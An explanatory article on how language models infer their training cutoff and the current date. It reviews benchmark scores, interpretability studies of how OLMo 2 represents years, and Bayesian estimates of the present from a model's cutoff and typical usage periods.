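The usual explanation is that people go on writing about a period for years after it ends. When a developer collects text in December 2024, the web holds several years of writing about 2021 but only the first reports about November 2024. Because the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered, a model that estimates its cutoff from the amount of text it has read about each period will place it too early. A careful estimate of the present date has to correct for this by assuming a later cutoff.

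There is good evidence that pre-training text can cover recent periods thinly. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in samples of OLMo 2's pre-training text, which runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second.

The LLMLagBench leaderboard shows how knowledge fades in some newer models. The table gives scores for individual months, counting back from the month of the stated cutoff. Each score is based on about 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

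| Model (stated cutoff) | 8 months before | 6 months before | 4 months before | 2 months before | Cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (August 2025) | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (January 2025) | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 0.14 |
| Grok-3 (November 2024) | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores low on the last six months before its stated cutoff, and GPT-5's score declines over the last three or four. Gemini 3 Pro's score stays high until shortly before its cutoff, and Grok-3's shows no decline by its cutoff month. Refusals could account for part of the decline in the first three models.

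These figures measure how much a model knows about each month. The claim that thin coverage causes models to name too early a cutoff is inferred from them. To test it directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with extra text about the last few months before the cutoff, and compare the cutoffs they name.

Grok-3 doesn't fit the explanation well, because its stated cutoff was October 2023 but its average score was 1.60 for both 2023 and 2024. These scores give no reason for a cutoff based on the model's own knowledge to fall in October 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 is a less clear case. Its stated cutoff was April 2024, the month with its lowest score before 2025 (0.54). Thin coverage might explain that date, but the model's score then rose to 1.21 for November 2024.

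Models may also be repeating other chatbots' statements about their cutoffs. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5 is September 2021. Two newer OpenAI models and OpenChat 3.5 gave the same month, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023, and five models from Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI gave that month, including both Grok models. The web contains many copies of such statements, and some developers train new models on the output of older ones. A model could learn a cutoff date from either source, even if that date has no connection to its own training data.

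This is also an inference, but it explains Grok-3's answer better than thin coverage does. Both causes may contribute in other models. The leaderboard lists no self-reported cutoffs for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show whether newer models still make the same mistake.

### What year does a model name?

A model could identify its cutoff exactly without treating that date as the present, so van Adrichem and colleagues tested which year OLMo 2 assumes it is. In August 2026 they published results from ten prompts that gave no date but led the model to name the current year, for example by starting a story set in that year.

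After pre-training alone, the model's answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on its size and the stage of training, which is at least seven years before its training text ends. The answers also varied with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 15 years for one version of the model.

After the first step of post-training, the same models named 2023 in response to every prompt. The probability they gave to the year they named rose from around 5% to between 50% and 60%. The finished OLMo 2 therefore fits the rule that a model takes its cutoff year for the present, but only because of post-training. Its answer was still out of date from the start, because the training text runs to December 2023 and nobody could have used the model before 2024.

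A model that gives 2023 as the current year does not necessarily answer other questions as if it were 2023. The researchers tried to infer which year models treat as current from their answers to two sets of factual questions, one about particular events and the other about the current state of affairs. Neither set gave a clear year.

### "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?"

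GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, answered "Yes" to this question in a small, informal test later that year. The test asked for one-word answers to questions that name a month but no year. A person would normally take "in December" to mean the most recent December. The model's other answers included these:

- Asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, it answered "Yes".
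- Asked about the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June, it answered "Enslaved".
- Asked who ruled Germany on 7 December, it answered "Adolf Hitler".

The model usually gave these answers a probability close to 100%. Neither changing the month nor replacing Obama with George Washington made a difference to the Obama answer. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 (with little reasoning before the answer) made similar mistakes, but nobody systematically measured how often.

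An outdated assumed date cannot explain these answers. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an unofficial list, gives GPT-4.1's cutoff as June 2024. If the model had assumed it was June 2024, the latest December would have been in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and the answer would have been no. "Yes" would fit a date between about 2010 and 2017. But the answer about Alabama would fit only a date in the 1860s or earlier, and the one about mammoths only a date thousands of years ago.

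One explanation is that the model fills in the year that best suits the rest of the question. The German example gives this some support. GPT-4.1 always said yes when asked whether Germany's rulers on 7 December were Nazis, but the probability of a yes fell to 20% when the date was 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the model may have taken the date to mean that year. A simpler version of this explanation is that "Germany" and "7 December" often appear near Hitler's name in the training text, and the model follows the association. GPT-5, however, put the probability of a yes at about 50% for both dates.

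The model may also read "in December" as "in any December". In its written reasoning about the mammoths, Gemini took the question to be whether they had ever been alive in December. When told that the user might not have meant this, it suggested the last December before the mammoths died out, but did not consider the most recent December.

Each explanation could be right for some questions. In either case, the model answers without working out which December was the most recent, which would require some assumption about the present. Requiring a one-word answer also hides how the model interpreted the question. When GPT-4.1 could answer the Alabama question in a full sentence, it usually made clear that it was describing the distant past.

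## How is the present year represented inside a model?

Small open models have two estimates of the current year. One comes from pre-training and is implied by the verb tenses they use, and the other comes from post-training and is the year they name when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford University, measured both, searched for them inside the model and tried to change them. Changing one mostly left the other where it was, even though the two can look like a single belief about the date because both usually fall within a year of the training cutoff in a finished model.

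### Two ways to get a year from a model

The associative current year is the year at which a model's verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. The researchers give the model an unfinished sentence, "In [year] there", and look at the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there" a model should expect "was" or "were", and after "In 2060 there" it should expect "will". The associative current year is the first year in the tested range for which:

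P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

Suppose a model gives the past-tense verbs a combined probability of 70% after "In 2021 there", 50% after "In 2022 there" and 35% after "In 2023 there". If the three present and future verbs get 20%, 40% and 55%, the associative current year is 2023, the first year in which they are more likely than the past-tense verbs. The present and future count together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs together had more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so ignoring other words makes little difference.

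The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most probable answer to each, and rounded the average to a whole year. Models that have only been pre-trained do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

### Verb tense and the training cutoff

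Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the associative year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method, which dates a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, was off by 2.71 years for the same models. The researchers also used prompts such as "In 2023 May there" to look for the month in which the tense switches. The table lists five of the models.

| Model | Training data ends | Associative year | Associative month |
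|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |

The monthly estimates were off by nine months on average. OLMo 2 7B was off by five years, accounting for more than half of the total error, and the other twelve models were off by just under five months on average. The odd wording may have caused the errors, since people seldom write the month after the year. But the method failed badly on one model in thirteen, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it for a model with an unknown cutoff.

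The tenses a model uses closely follow its training text. OLMo 2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a large, general collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. The 1B model's associative year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second, and the 7B model's was 2022 and then 2024. The researchers also counted verbs in samples of the training text. When they counted only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs, the tense switched at 2020 in the first stage's text and 2024 in the second's. When they counted any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs, it switched at 2017 and 2023. Simple word counts therefore give dates similar to the models', especially for the second stage.

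### Finding the year inside the model

A model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. To find out which part of an activation determines the tense, the researchers used interchange interventions. One works like this:

1. Run the model on "In 1960, there" and confirm that it predicts a past-tense verb.
2. Run it on "In 2060, there" and record the activation at the last token of the year in one layer.
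3. Run the 1960 sentence again, but at that token and layer replace one part of the activation with the same part from the 2060 sentence.
4. Check whether the model now predicts "will", "is" or "are".

If it does so for many pairs of years, the replaced part carries information that the model uses to choose the tense. It is hard to know which part to replace, because the information may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. It learns a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, by adjusting the weights until the replacements have the expected effect as often as possible.

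Van Adrichem and colleagues trained the search on 20,480 pairs of sentences with years from 1000 to 4000 and tested it on 1,024 others. In OLMo 2 7B they found a one-dimensional subspace, meaning a single direction, that controlled the tense. It worked from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers, at the last token of the year. (OLMo 2 reads "2002" as two tokens, "200" and "2".)

Several checks suggest that this direction has something to do with years:

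- A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs. These are the pairs in which the tense should have stayed the same anyway.
- The search found nothing in a copy of the network with random weights.
- Values taken from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed to change the tense. The best layer managed 46%.
- Values taken from sums such as "999 − 1 + 1789 is" changed the tense every time in some early layers, in 35% of cases by layer 20, and never by layer 30.

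The sums show that the direction encodes the size of any four-digit number in the early layers and becomes specific to numbers that refer to time in later layers.

The researchers then tried knockouts, which remove a part of the computation instead of replacing it. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on one token at a time. For each knockout, they set the output of one of these components to zero, for one token and five consecutive layers, and measured how much the probabilities of the verbs changed. Across 70 sentences, the knockouts with the largest effects were in the early layers at the year and in the late layers at the last word. This fits a process in which the model computes the tense from the year and then passes the result to the last word, where it predicts the verb.

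Intervening on a learned direction can produce the expected output even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing part of an activation can switch on a dormant pathway, a route through the network that has no influence in normal use. One check is to replace the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from Makelov and colleagues in which replacing the activation along one direction reduced a model's preference between two answers by 46.7%, while replacing the component's whole output changed it by 8%. Van Adrichem and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their knockout results also implicate the same token and layers, which makes a dormant pathway a less likely explanation, but the evidence for the location is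 stronger than the evidence for the exact direction.

### The year a model names

The declarative year, by contrast, is not stable in OLMo 2 until the first step of post-training, which is fine-tuning on example answers. From then on it is always 2023, which is also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

This could have happened because the model learned to answer questions or because it learned the year from the examples. To separate the two, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. This model also named the same year for every prompt, 2021, but gave its answers a probability of only 19%, compared with 48% for a model fine-tuned on the full data. Learning to answer questions is therefore enough to make the model name a year consistently, but not enough to make that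 year correct. The model almost certainly learned 2021 in pre-training, because the fine-tuning data no longer contained any years.

They also fine-tuned eight models on data in which they had shifted every four-digit number up or down by a fixed amount. Adding 200, for example, turns 2023 into 2223. In all eight models, the declarative year moved by the same amount, to within a year. The years in the fine-tuning data therefore largely determine a model's declarative year.

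The researchers had less success finding a mechanism behind the declarative year, and they conclude that no consistent causal pathway produces it. They ran knockouts on OLMo 2 7B with four kinds of prompt, which asked for either today's date or the current year, either as a question or as a label for the model to complete, such as "Current year:". Each kind had ten versions with different examples in front. The same tokens and layers mattered within each group of ten, but they differed between groups. The first token of the text often had the largest effect even when it was unrelated to time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the first token of any text.

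This conclusion is tentative, partly because the two groups of prompts differed in more than their wording. The examples before the "date" prompts were about historical events, while those before the "year" prompts gave a month and a weekday. The test also followed only the first three digits of the year, so it would miss whatever determines whether the model answers 2021 or 2023. The model appears to be the version from before fine-tuning, when the declarative year is still unstable, and a fine-tuned model might have a more consistent pathway. The researchers report no interchange interventions for the declarative year, so they looked less hard for a mechanism behind it than for one behind the tenses.

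### Attempts to change the year

If a model had a single representation of the present year, changing it should change both the verbs and the stated year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on versions of OLMo 2 1B in three ways:

- They put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt.
- They used the models fine-tuned on shifted years.
- They edited the weights directly, with one method that rewrites a single fact (for the declarative year) and another that rewrites many associations at once (for the associative year).

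The researchers tried the system prompt with all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A model that had seen a system prompt with the year 2023 during fine-tuning named the target year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a model that hadn't. But the associative year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. The table shows six of the targets for which the researchers compared all the methods. Each cell gives the declarative year and then the associative year.

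| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit of the declarative year | Edit of the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2020 | 2005, 2023 | 2023, 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
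| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years matched the associative target in one of eight models, the one with a target of 2029. It came much closer to the target for moderately later years than for earlier ones, reaching 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for 2058. A likely reason is that pre-training text contains hardly any past-tense sentences about 2041 but a huge number about 2005, which a little fine-tuning cannot outweigh.

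Weight editing moved the years close to their targets, but each edit changed only the year it was meant for. Edits to the associative year brought it within six years of the target in all eight tests, while the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The researchers don't report trying both edits in one model, though that might well move both years.

The 1.7% figure probably understates the system prompt's effect. The associative year is only the first year at which the tenses cross, and they may cross again later. The researchers also scored how well the tenses fitted the target year from 1900 to 2250, with 0 as a perfect fit. When told that it was 2223, the model without the special preparation still switched tense at 2023. If it had then favoured the present and future for every year until 2222, it could not have scored better than about 0.4 (assuming the usual natural logarithms). It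 scored 0.30, so it must have returned to the past tense for some of those years, which is correct if the year is 2223. With the same target, the model with only its declarative year edited scored 0.73. The prompt therefore seems to influence the tenses somewhat, though not enough to move the first crossing.

Larger models gave mixed results. The researchers tried the system prompt on models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and on OLMo 2 7B. The table shows how often each year matched the target exactly.

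| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Size alone doesn't explain these differences. Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on both measures, and for Gemma 3 4B the prompt changed the tenses more reliably than it changed the stated year. The best result for the associative year was 53.3%, well above 1.7% but far from complete. All of these models are open and much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current flagship model would do. Most of the targets are also decades or centuries from the cutoff, whereas a model in ordinary use needs to adjust by only a year or two.

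### Is the tense measure about "now"?

The associative year could be a representation of the present, or it could reflect which verbs usually accompany which years. Much of the evidence fits the second, simpler explanation. Someone writing in 2019 would say that in 2021 there "will" be an election, someone writing in 2021 that there "is" one, and someone writing in 2023 that there "was" one. A model trained on all three learns how often each verb follows "2021". The past tense becomes the most common once enough people have written about the year afterwards, which they have not yet had time to do for years near the cutoff. The switch between tenses would therefore fall close to the cutoff even if the model did not represent the present. The word counts in OLMo 2's training text show this pattern.

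The measure also stops working when the sentence doesn't give the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 29 phrases about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". OLMo 2, whose training text ends in 2023, favoured the past tense throughout, even for events in 2026 and 2028. A model that located events relative to its present should have changed tense. The test is not entirely fair because sentences that begin "During the Olympics, there" are usually about the past, but the result is what we would expect if the tense depends on the number in the sentence.

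A second test asked for the latest instance of something that recurs, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models answered correctly for 2023 only 4% of the time. Another 81% of their answers were correct for an earlier year, and they invented the rest. After fine-tuning, they refused to answer 54% of the questions and gave up-to-date answers to 25%. The boundary in their tenses evidently doesn't help them choose the latest of several facts.

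Still, the model seems to have generalised from the years in its training data to a rule that years beyond a certain point do not take the past tense, rather than just memorising which verbs go with each year. The direction that controls tense worked for years between 1000 and 4000, and the training data must contain hardly any text that pairs a verb with 3127. The switch also appeared with other verbs and sentence forms.

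Such a rule separates dates before the end of 2023 from later ones, but the dividing point doesn't move as time passes, so the rule cannot serve as a *de nunc* belief. The professor who believed all morning that his meeting started at noon needed something that changed when noon came. In a model with fixed weights, only the context can supply that change, so a good test of whether the tenses reflect a present is whether they follow a date in the context. They barely do in OLMo 2 1B, but they follow it about half the time in Qwen3.5-27B, which makes it harder to defend the claim that tense in that model only records which words go together.

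### A timeline with no present marked on it

Other research has found that models arrange dates in order. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read a quantity, such as a year, from a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used such probes to read the dates of historical events and the locations of places. More complicated probes did hardly any better, which suggests that models store the information in a simple form.

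This order can come from word counts alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from the observation that how often two years appear near each other in text depends mostly on the gap between them. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of two years i and j, the frequency with which they appear together is roughly:

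Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(gap between i and j)

C gets smaller as the gap grows. A program that learns only from such pairs will provably place the years in order along a smooth curve. This curve appears in simple word models trained on Wikipedia, and a very similar one appears inside large language models.

In this theory, years differ only in their position on the curve, so no point on the curve means "now". A probe that reads a year from a model's activations is therefore not evidence that the model represents the present.

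*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whole historical periods. The researchers had models perform the same tasks as if in different eras, from Old English or ancient Chinese to the modern language, and averaged the activations for each era. Subtracting the modern average from an older one gives a direction towards the older period. When they added this direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations as it wrote, its English came to resemble Shakespeare's, with "thou" and "liue". The model also mentioned fewer people and things from after the period, though these still made up about a quarter of those it named. The eras form a curved path in the activations, with a similar shape in Chinese and English, so the researchers argue that the two languages share one representation of historical time.

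The evidence for a shared path comes from only four points per language, and the study could not fully separate a period from its style of writing. The evidence also doesn't show how models represent the present year, because the "modern" period for English runs from 1700 to today, which puts 1750 and 2026 at the same point.

### Past events and recently learned facts

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained probes that separated past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy. This does not establish that the model represents the present, because the probes could succeed by detecting whether an event is familiar from training, with no information about dates. Events that happened before the training text ended are usually described in it, and later events are not.

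*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) showed that activations also carry information about the order in which a model learned things. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages, each with facts about a different set of people under made-up names. Afterwards, the average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A probe could distinguish names from the first and last stages with about 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on. Training the model again on one of the earlier sets moved that set to the recent end of the line. Names the model had never seen were at the other end.

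With further fine-tuning, the model could also identify the stage that the name in an unfamiliar question came from, with about 80% accuracy. Models can therefore use information about when they learned something, but this is different from when it happened. Pre-training normally mixes text from many years, so a model may learn about the French Revolution just after it is trained on last month's news. The order of learning could help to date the end of the training text only if the developer had presented the text roughly in the order it was written.

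### A reference year from similarity judgements

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, make a bolder claim, that larger models spontaneously adopt a "subjective temporal reference point". They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes a million ratings per model. People tend to notice differences less as quantities get larger, and the researchers expected models to treat distance from the present in the same way. They compared the ratings with a formula for the distance between years i and j, where R is the reference year:

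d(i, j) = |log |R − i| − log |R − j||

For two years on the same side of a reference year R, the distance between them is the difference between the logarithms of how many years each is from R. For years on opposite sides, it is the sum of those logarithms. Five years therefore count for far more near the present than in the seventeenth century. If R is 2025, 2015 and 2020 are about 0.69 apart, while 1615 and 1620 are only about 0.01 apart.

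The researchers estimated each model's reference year by finding where neighbouring years got the lowest similarity ratings. This gave a fairly clear year for five of the twelve models: 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. But in the rest of their analysis, they set the reference year, R, to 2025 for every model. They reasoned that other properties of years also affect the ratings, so fitting R to the data might give uninterpretable results. This concern is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that the ratings reveal a reference year. Because they fixed R in advance, a good fit cannot show that 2025 is the right year.

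The formula predicted the ratings better than two alternatives in six of the twelve models. One alternative ignored the present and compared the logarithms of the years, and the other counted how many digits differed. One of these alternatives fitted better in four models, and none of the three fitted the two smallest Llama models. As a control, the researchers asked for the similarity of numbers without calling them years. For GPT-4o, the formula centred on 2025 explained 65% of the variation in the ratings of numbers but only 54% for years, so its fit is weak evidence of a sense of time.

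Li and colleagues also identified neurons inside the models, around 1% of those they examined, that responded more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". In the larger models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near the proposed reference year and rose on either side. Using linear probes, they found that the early layers mostly carried the numerical distance between two years, and that the distance based on 2025 became easier to read in later layers.

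This doesn't necessarily mean that the models treat a recent year as the present. The researchers found a similar pattern in embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They suggest that far-future years look alike because there is little distinct text about them, and the same could be true of the distant past. Neighbouring years would then seem most different in the period where the training text covers each year in the most detail, which may be well before the cutoff. That would explain why Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o have reference years fourteen years apart, although their stated cutoffs are only two months apart.

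## What should a model infer about the date from its own cutoff?

A model with no date in its context can estimate one by starting from its cutoff and adding the time that has probably passed since then:

present = true cutoff + delay before release + time since release

The model can't know the delay or the time since release, so it should give each possible value a probability. Call the cutoff C, the delay D and the time since release S. If D and S are independent, the probability that the present is some date n is:

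P(present = n) = Σ P(D = d) × P(S = n − C − d), added up over every possible delay d

For each possible delay, this multiplies the delay's probability by the probability that the model has been in use for exactly the remaining time.

There is always some delay between a model's training cutoff and its release. Paleka and colleagues point out that the release date is a strict upper limit on the cutoff, because a model's weights cannot contain text that nobody had written yet. Post-training and testing also take time, so a released model is almost never being used on its cutoff date. Only the developer's own staff could have used it anywhere near that date.

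A model that assumes the current year is its cutoff year will sometimes be right, depending on when in the year its training text ends. Models whose text ends in December, such as Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, are released after that year is over, but a model with a January cutoff may be in use for several months before the year changes.

The delay between a model's training cutoff and its release varies a good deal. In the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected, Grok-3 came out less than three months after its stated cutoff, and GPT-OSS-120B came out about a year after. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap was shrinking, but the trend is not steady. According to Anthropic's prompts, the gap was six and a half months for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two and a half for Claude Opus 4.7.

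### A worked example

Claude Sonnet 4 has a stated cutoff of January 2025, and Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025. Suppose that people use it at a constant rate for the next 24 months. Of those 730 days, 224 fall in 2025, 365 in 2026 and 141 in 2027. The probability that a given query comes in 2025 is then about 0.3, compared with 0.5 for 2026 and 0.2 for 2027.

People may instead use a model heavily at first and then move to newer ones. Suppose that use falls by the same proportion every month, so that the average query arrives nine months after release. The release is about 7.4 months before the end of 2025, so the probability of 2025 is:

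1 − e^(−7.4/9) ≈ 0.56

The table adds two more assumptions for comparison.

| Assumed use after release | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for 14 months | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Constant for 24 months | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Exponential decline, mean of 9 months | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Exponential decline, mean of 12 months | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The shape of the usage curve matters as well as its length. Constant use for 24 months and exponential decline with a mean of 12 months have the same average, but they make different years most likely.

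All four curves are assumptions, though their lengths are realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is due for retirement 14 months after its release, and Claude Haiku 3 lasted 25 months. But these dates show only how long a model was available, not how much people used it. Use may also drop suddenly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* said that Sonnet 4.5 would soon disappear from the list of models in the app, months before its retirement date. A developer has records of past use and could use them to give its models a much better curve.

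The example also takes the release date as known, but a model cannot learn its own release date from text that ends before it. If the model assigns equal probability to release delays of three, six and nine months from the end of January 2025, and assumes constant use for 24 months, the probabilities become 0.21 for 2025, 0.50 for 2026 and 0.29 for 2027. They shift towards later years because Claude Sonnet 4's real delay, just under four months, was shorter than the six-month average of those delays.

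The estimate doesn't change while the model is in use, so 2025 gets a probability of only 0.31 even on the day of release. But if the assumptions about use are right, 31% of queries arrive in 2025, so the estimate is accurate for the queries as a whole.

### Starting from the wrong cutoff

Claude Sonnet 4's self-reported cutoff is April 2024, nine months before the stated cutoff. If the model starts from April 2024, its whole estimate moves back nine months. With constant use for 24 months, the most probable year becomes 2025, at 0.50, instead of 2026, which gets 0.32. The remaining 0.18 goes to 2024, which ended before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model. With exponential decline in use and a mean of nine months, the probability of 2024 rises to 0.38.

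An earlier version of Anthropic's help page lists April 2024 as the cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been repeating that date, although the match could be a coincidence.

The same edition gives March 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4's training data, later than the January date used here. Either date works as the starting point, as long as the delay is counted from that date. The delay is just under four months from the end of January and under two from the end of March.

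Since self-reported cutoffs tend to be too early, a model should treat C as uncertain too, and put most of the probability on dates later than the one that first seems right. A fixed correction of nine months would be a mistake, because some self-reported cutoffs are too late.

A cutoff in the system prompt is usually better evidence than the model's own impression, but it can be wrong. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.4's built-in prompt gives a cutoff of June 2024. One user got the model to describe news up to June 2025 without a web search. A cutoff mentioned earlier in the conversation may belong to another model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) warns the model that users can switch models partway through, so earlier messages that give a different cutoff may be accurate.

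### How clues change the estimate

Everything else in the context is possible evidence about the date. By Bayes' theorem, the model should multiply the probability it already gives each year by the chance of seeing that evidence in that year, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a user mentions a product that does not appear in the model's training text. Such mentions become more likely as time passes, because companies keep launching products. The table assumes constant use over 24 months, and the chances in the third column are invented for the example.

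| Year | Probability before the clue | Chance of the clue in that year | Probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2026 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 2027 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

One unfamiliar name is weak evidence, since the product may just be obscure. The absence of unfamiliar names is even weaker evidence, raising the probability that the year is 2025 only from 0.31 to 0.38.

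A software version can be more informative. If a program gets a new version every year and the context mentions one two versions later than any in the training text, at least a year has probably passed since the cutoff.

If a log file is dated 14 March 2026, the present can't be earlier than that, which leaves a probability of 0.68 for 2026 and 0.32 for 2027. People mostly work on recent files, so the model should also favour the weeks just after 14 March over the following year.

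Dates on documents can be wrong, however. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages from before October 2024 about the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. The latest event mentioned in a document may therefore be a better guide than its date. A file's date can also be too late, if the computer's clock was wrong or the file is part of a work of fiction. A model should keep a small probability for earlier dates in case the evidence is mistaken or staged.

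The questions themselves are clues too. A user who asks for the score of a match probably believes that the match is over.

Models can make inferences like these when asked. In May 2026 the blogger sphelps, in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, told several chatbots to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their training cutoff and to list what they could infer, along with their evidence and confidence. (Reasoning "anthropically" means reasoning from one's own situation as an observer.)

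Claude Opus 4.7 used the date at the end of another model's name to work out when that model was released. In the programming tool Claude Code, Opus 4.7 inferred from a version number that Linux kernel 7.0 was out, but added that it might be reading too much into a single piece of text. The weights were the same in both cases, but the inferences hardly overlapped because the contexts were different.

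This is a weak test of whether a model can estimate the date. The transcripts from ChatGPT and Claude's web version show that their system prompts already contained the date, and sphelps did not check that the clues the models cited were real. The instructions also told the models to reason this way. Without such instructions, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 named its cutoff year, without allowing for the time since.

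### When the date changes after the estimate

Bayesian reasoning normally relies on a rule called conditionalisation. After learning some evidence E, a person's new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal their earlier confidence in H on the assumption that E is true:

P_new(H) = P_old(H given E)

This works for the clues above because the model uses them all at effectively the same moment, so whether "This conversation is taking place in 2026" is true doesn't change during the calculation.

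Conditionalisation doesn't work for beliefs that become true or false as time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Perry's professor, who at 11.30 is certain that it is not yet noon. The rule can never lower a certainty, so he would still be certain at noon and would miss his meeting. It also can't raise a probability from zero, so he could never come to believe that it is noon. The rule suits questions with a fixed answer, such as the atomic number of lead.

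Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Namjoong Kim matches each belief to its counterpart on the next day. For example, a person's confidence on Thursday that "it rained yesterday" should follow from their confidence on Wednesday that "it is raining today". Others, including Joseph Halpern, carry over only beliefs with a date attached, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and work out the other beliefs from those. Both approaches need some information about how much time has passed.

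For an estimate of the date, the repair is simple if the elapsed time is known. Before taking in any new clues, move the whole estimate forward:

P_new(present = n) = P_old(present = n − elapsed time)

Someone who was 60% sure that it was Monday should be 60% sure a day later that it is Tuesday. If the elapsed time is uncertain, the estimate should also widen. This matters when a user returns to an old conversation. The context still contains the model's earlier remark that it is probably March 2026, but that was an estimate for the day the model wrote it.

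### What should the model say?

A user who asks what year it is could get a refusal, the cutoff year or an estimate. A refusal is honest, because the model doesn't know the year, but it ignores useful information. Refusing also doesn't help with questions that depend on the date without mentioning it, such as how old someone born in 1990 is, which the model can't answer without assuming a year. Stating the cutoff year as if it were certain is worse, because the model has good reason to think that time has passed since then.

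The best reply is usually an estimate with a short explanation: "It's probably 2026, but I can't be certain. My training data ends in early 2025, and people usually use models for a year or more after that." If the user insists on a single year, the model can give the most probable one. When an error would be serious, it should ask the user or check a clock first. Asking takes little time in a chat but can hold up an automated job if nobody is there to answer.

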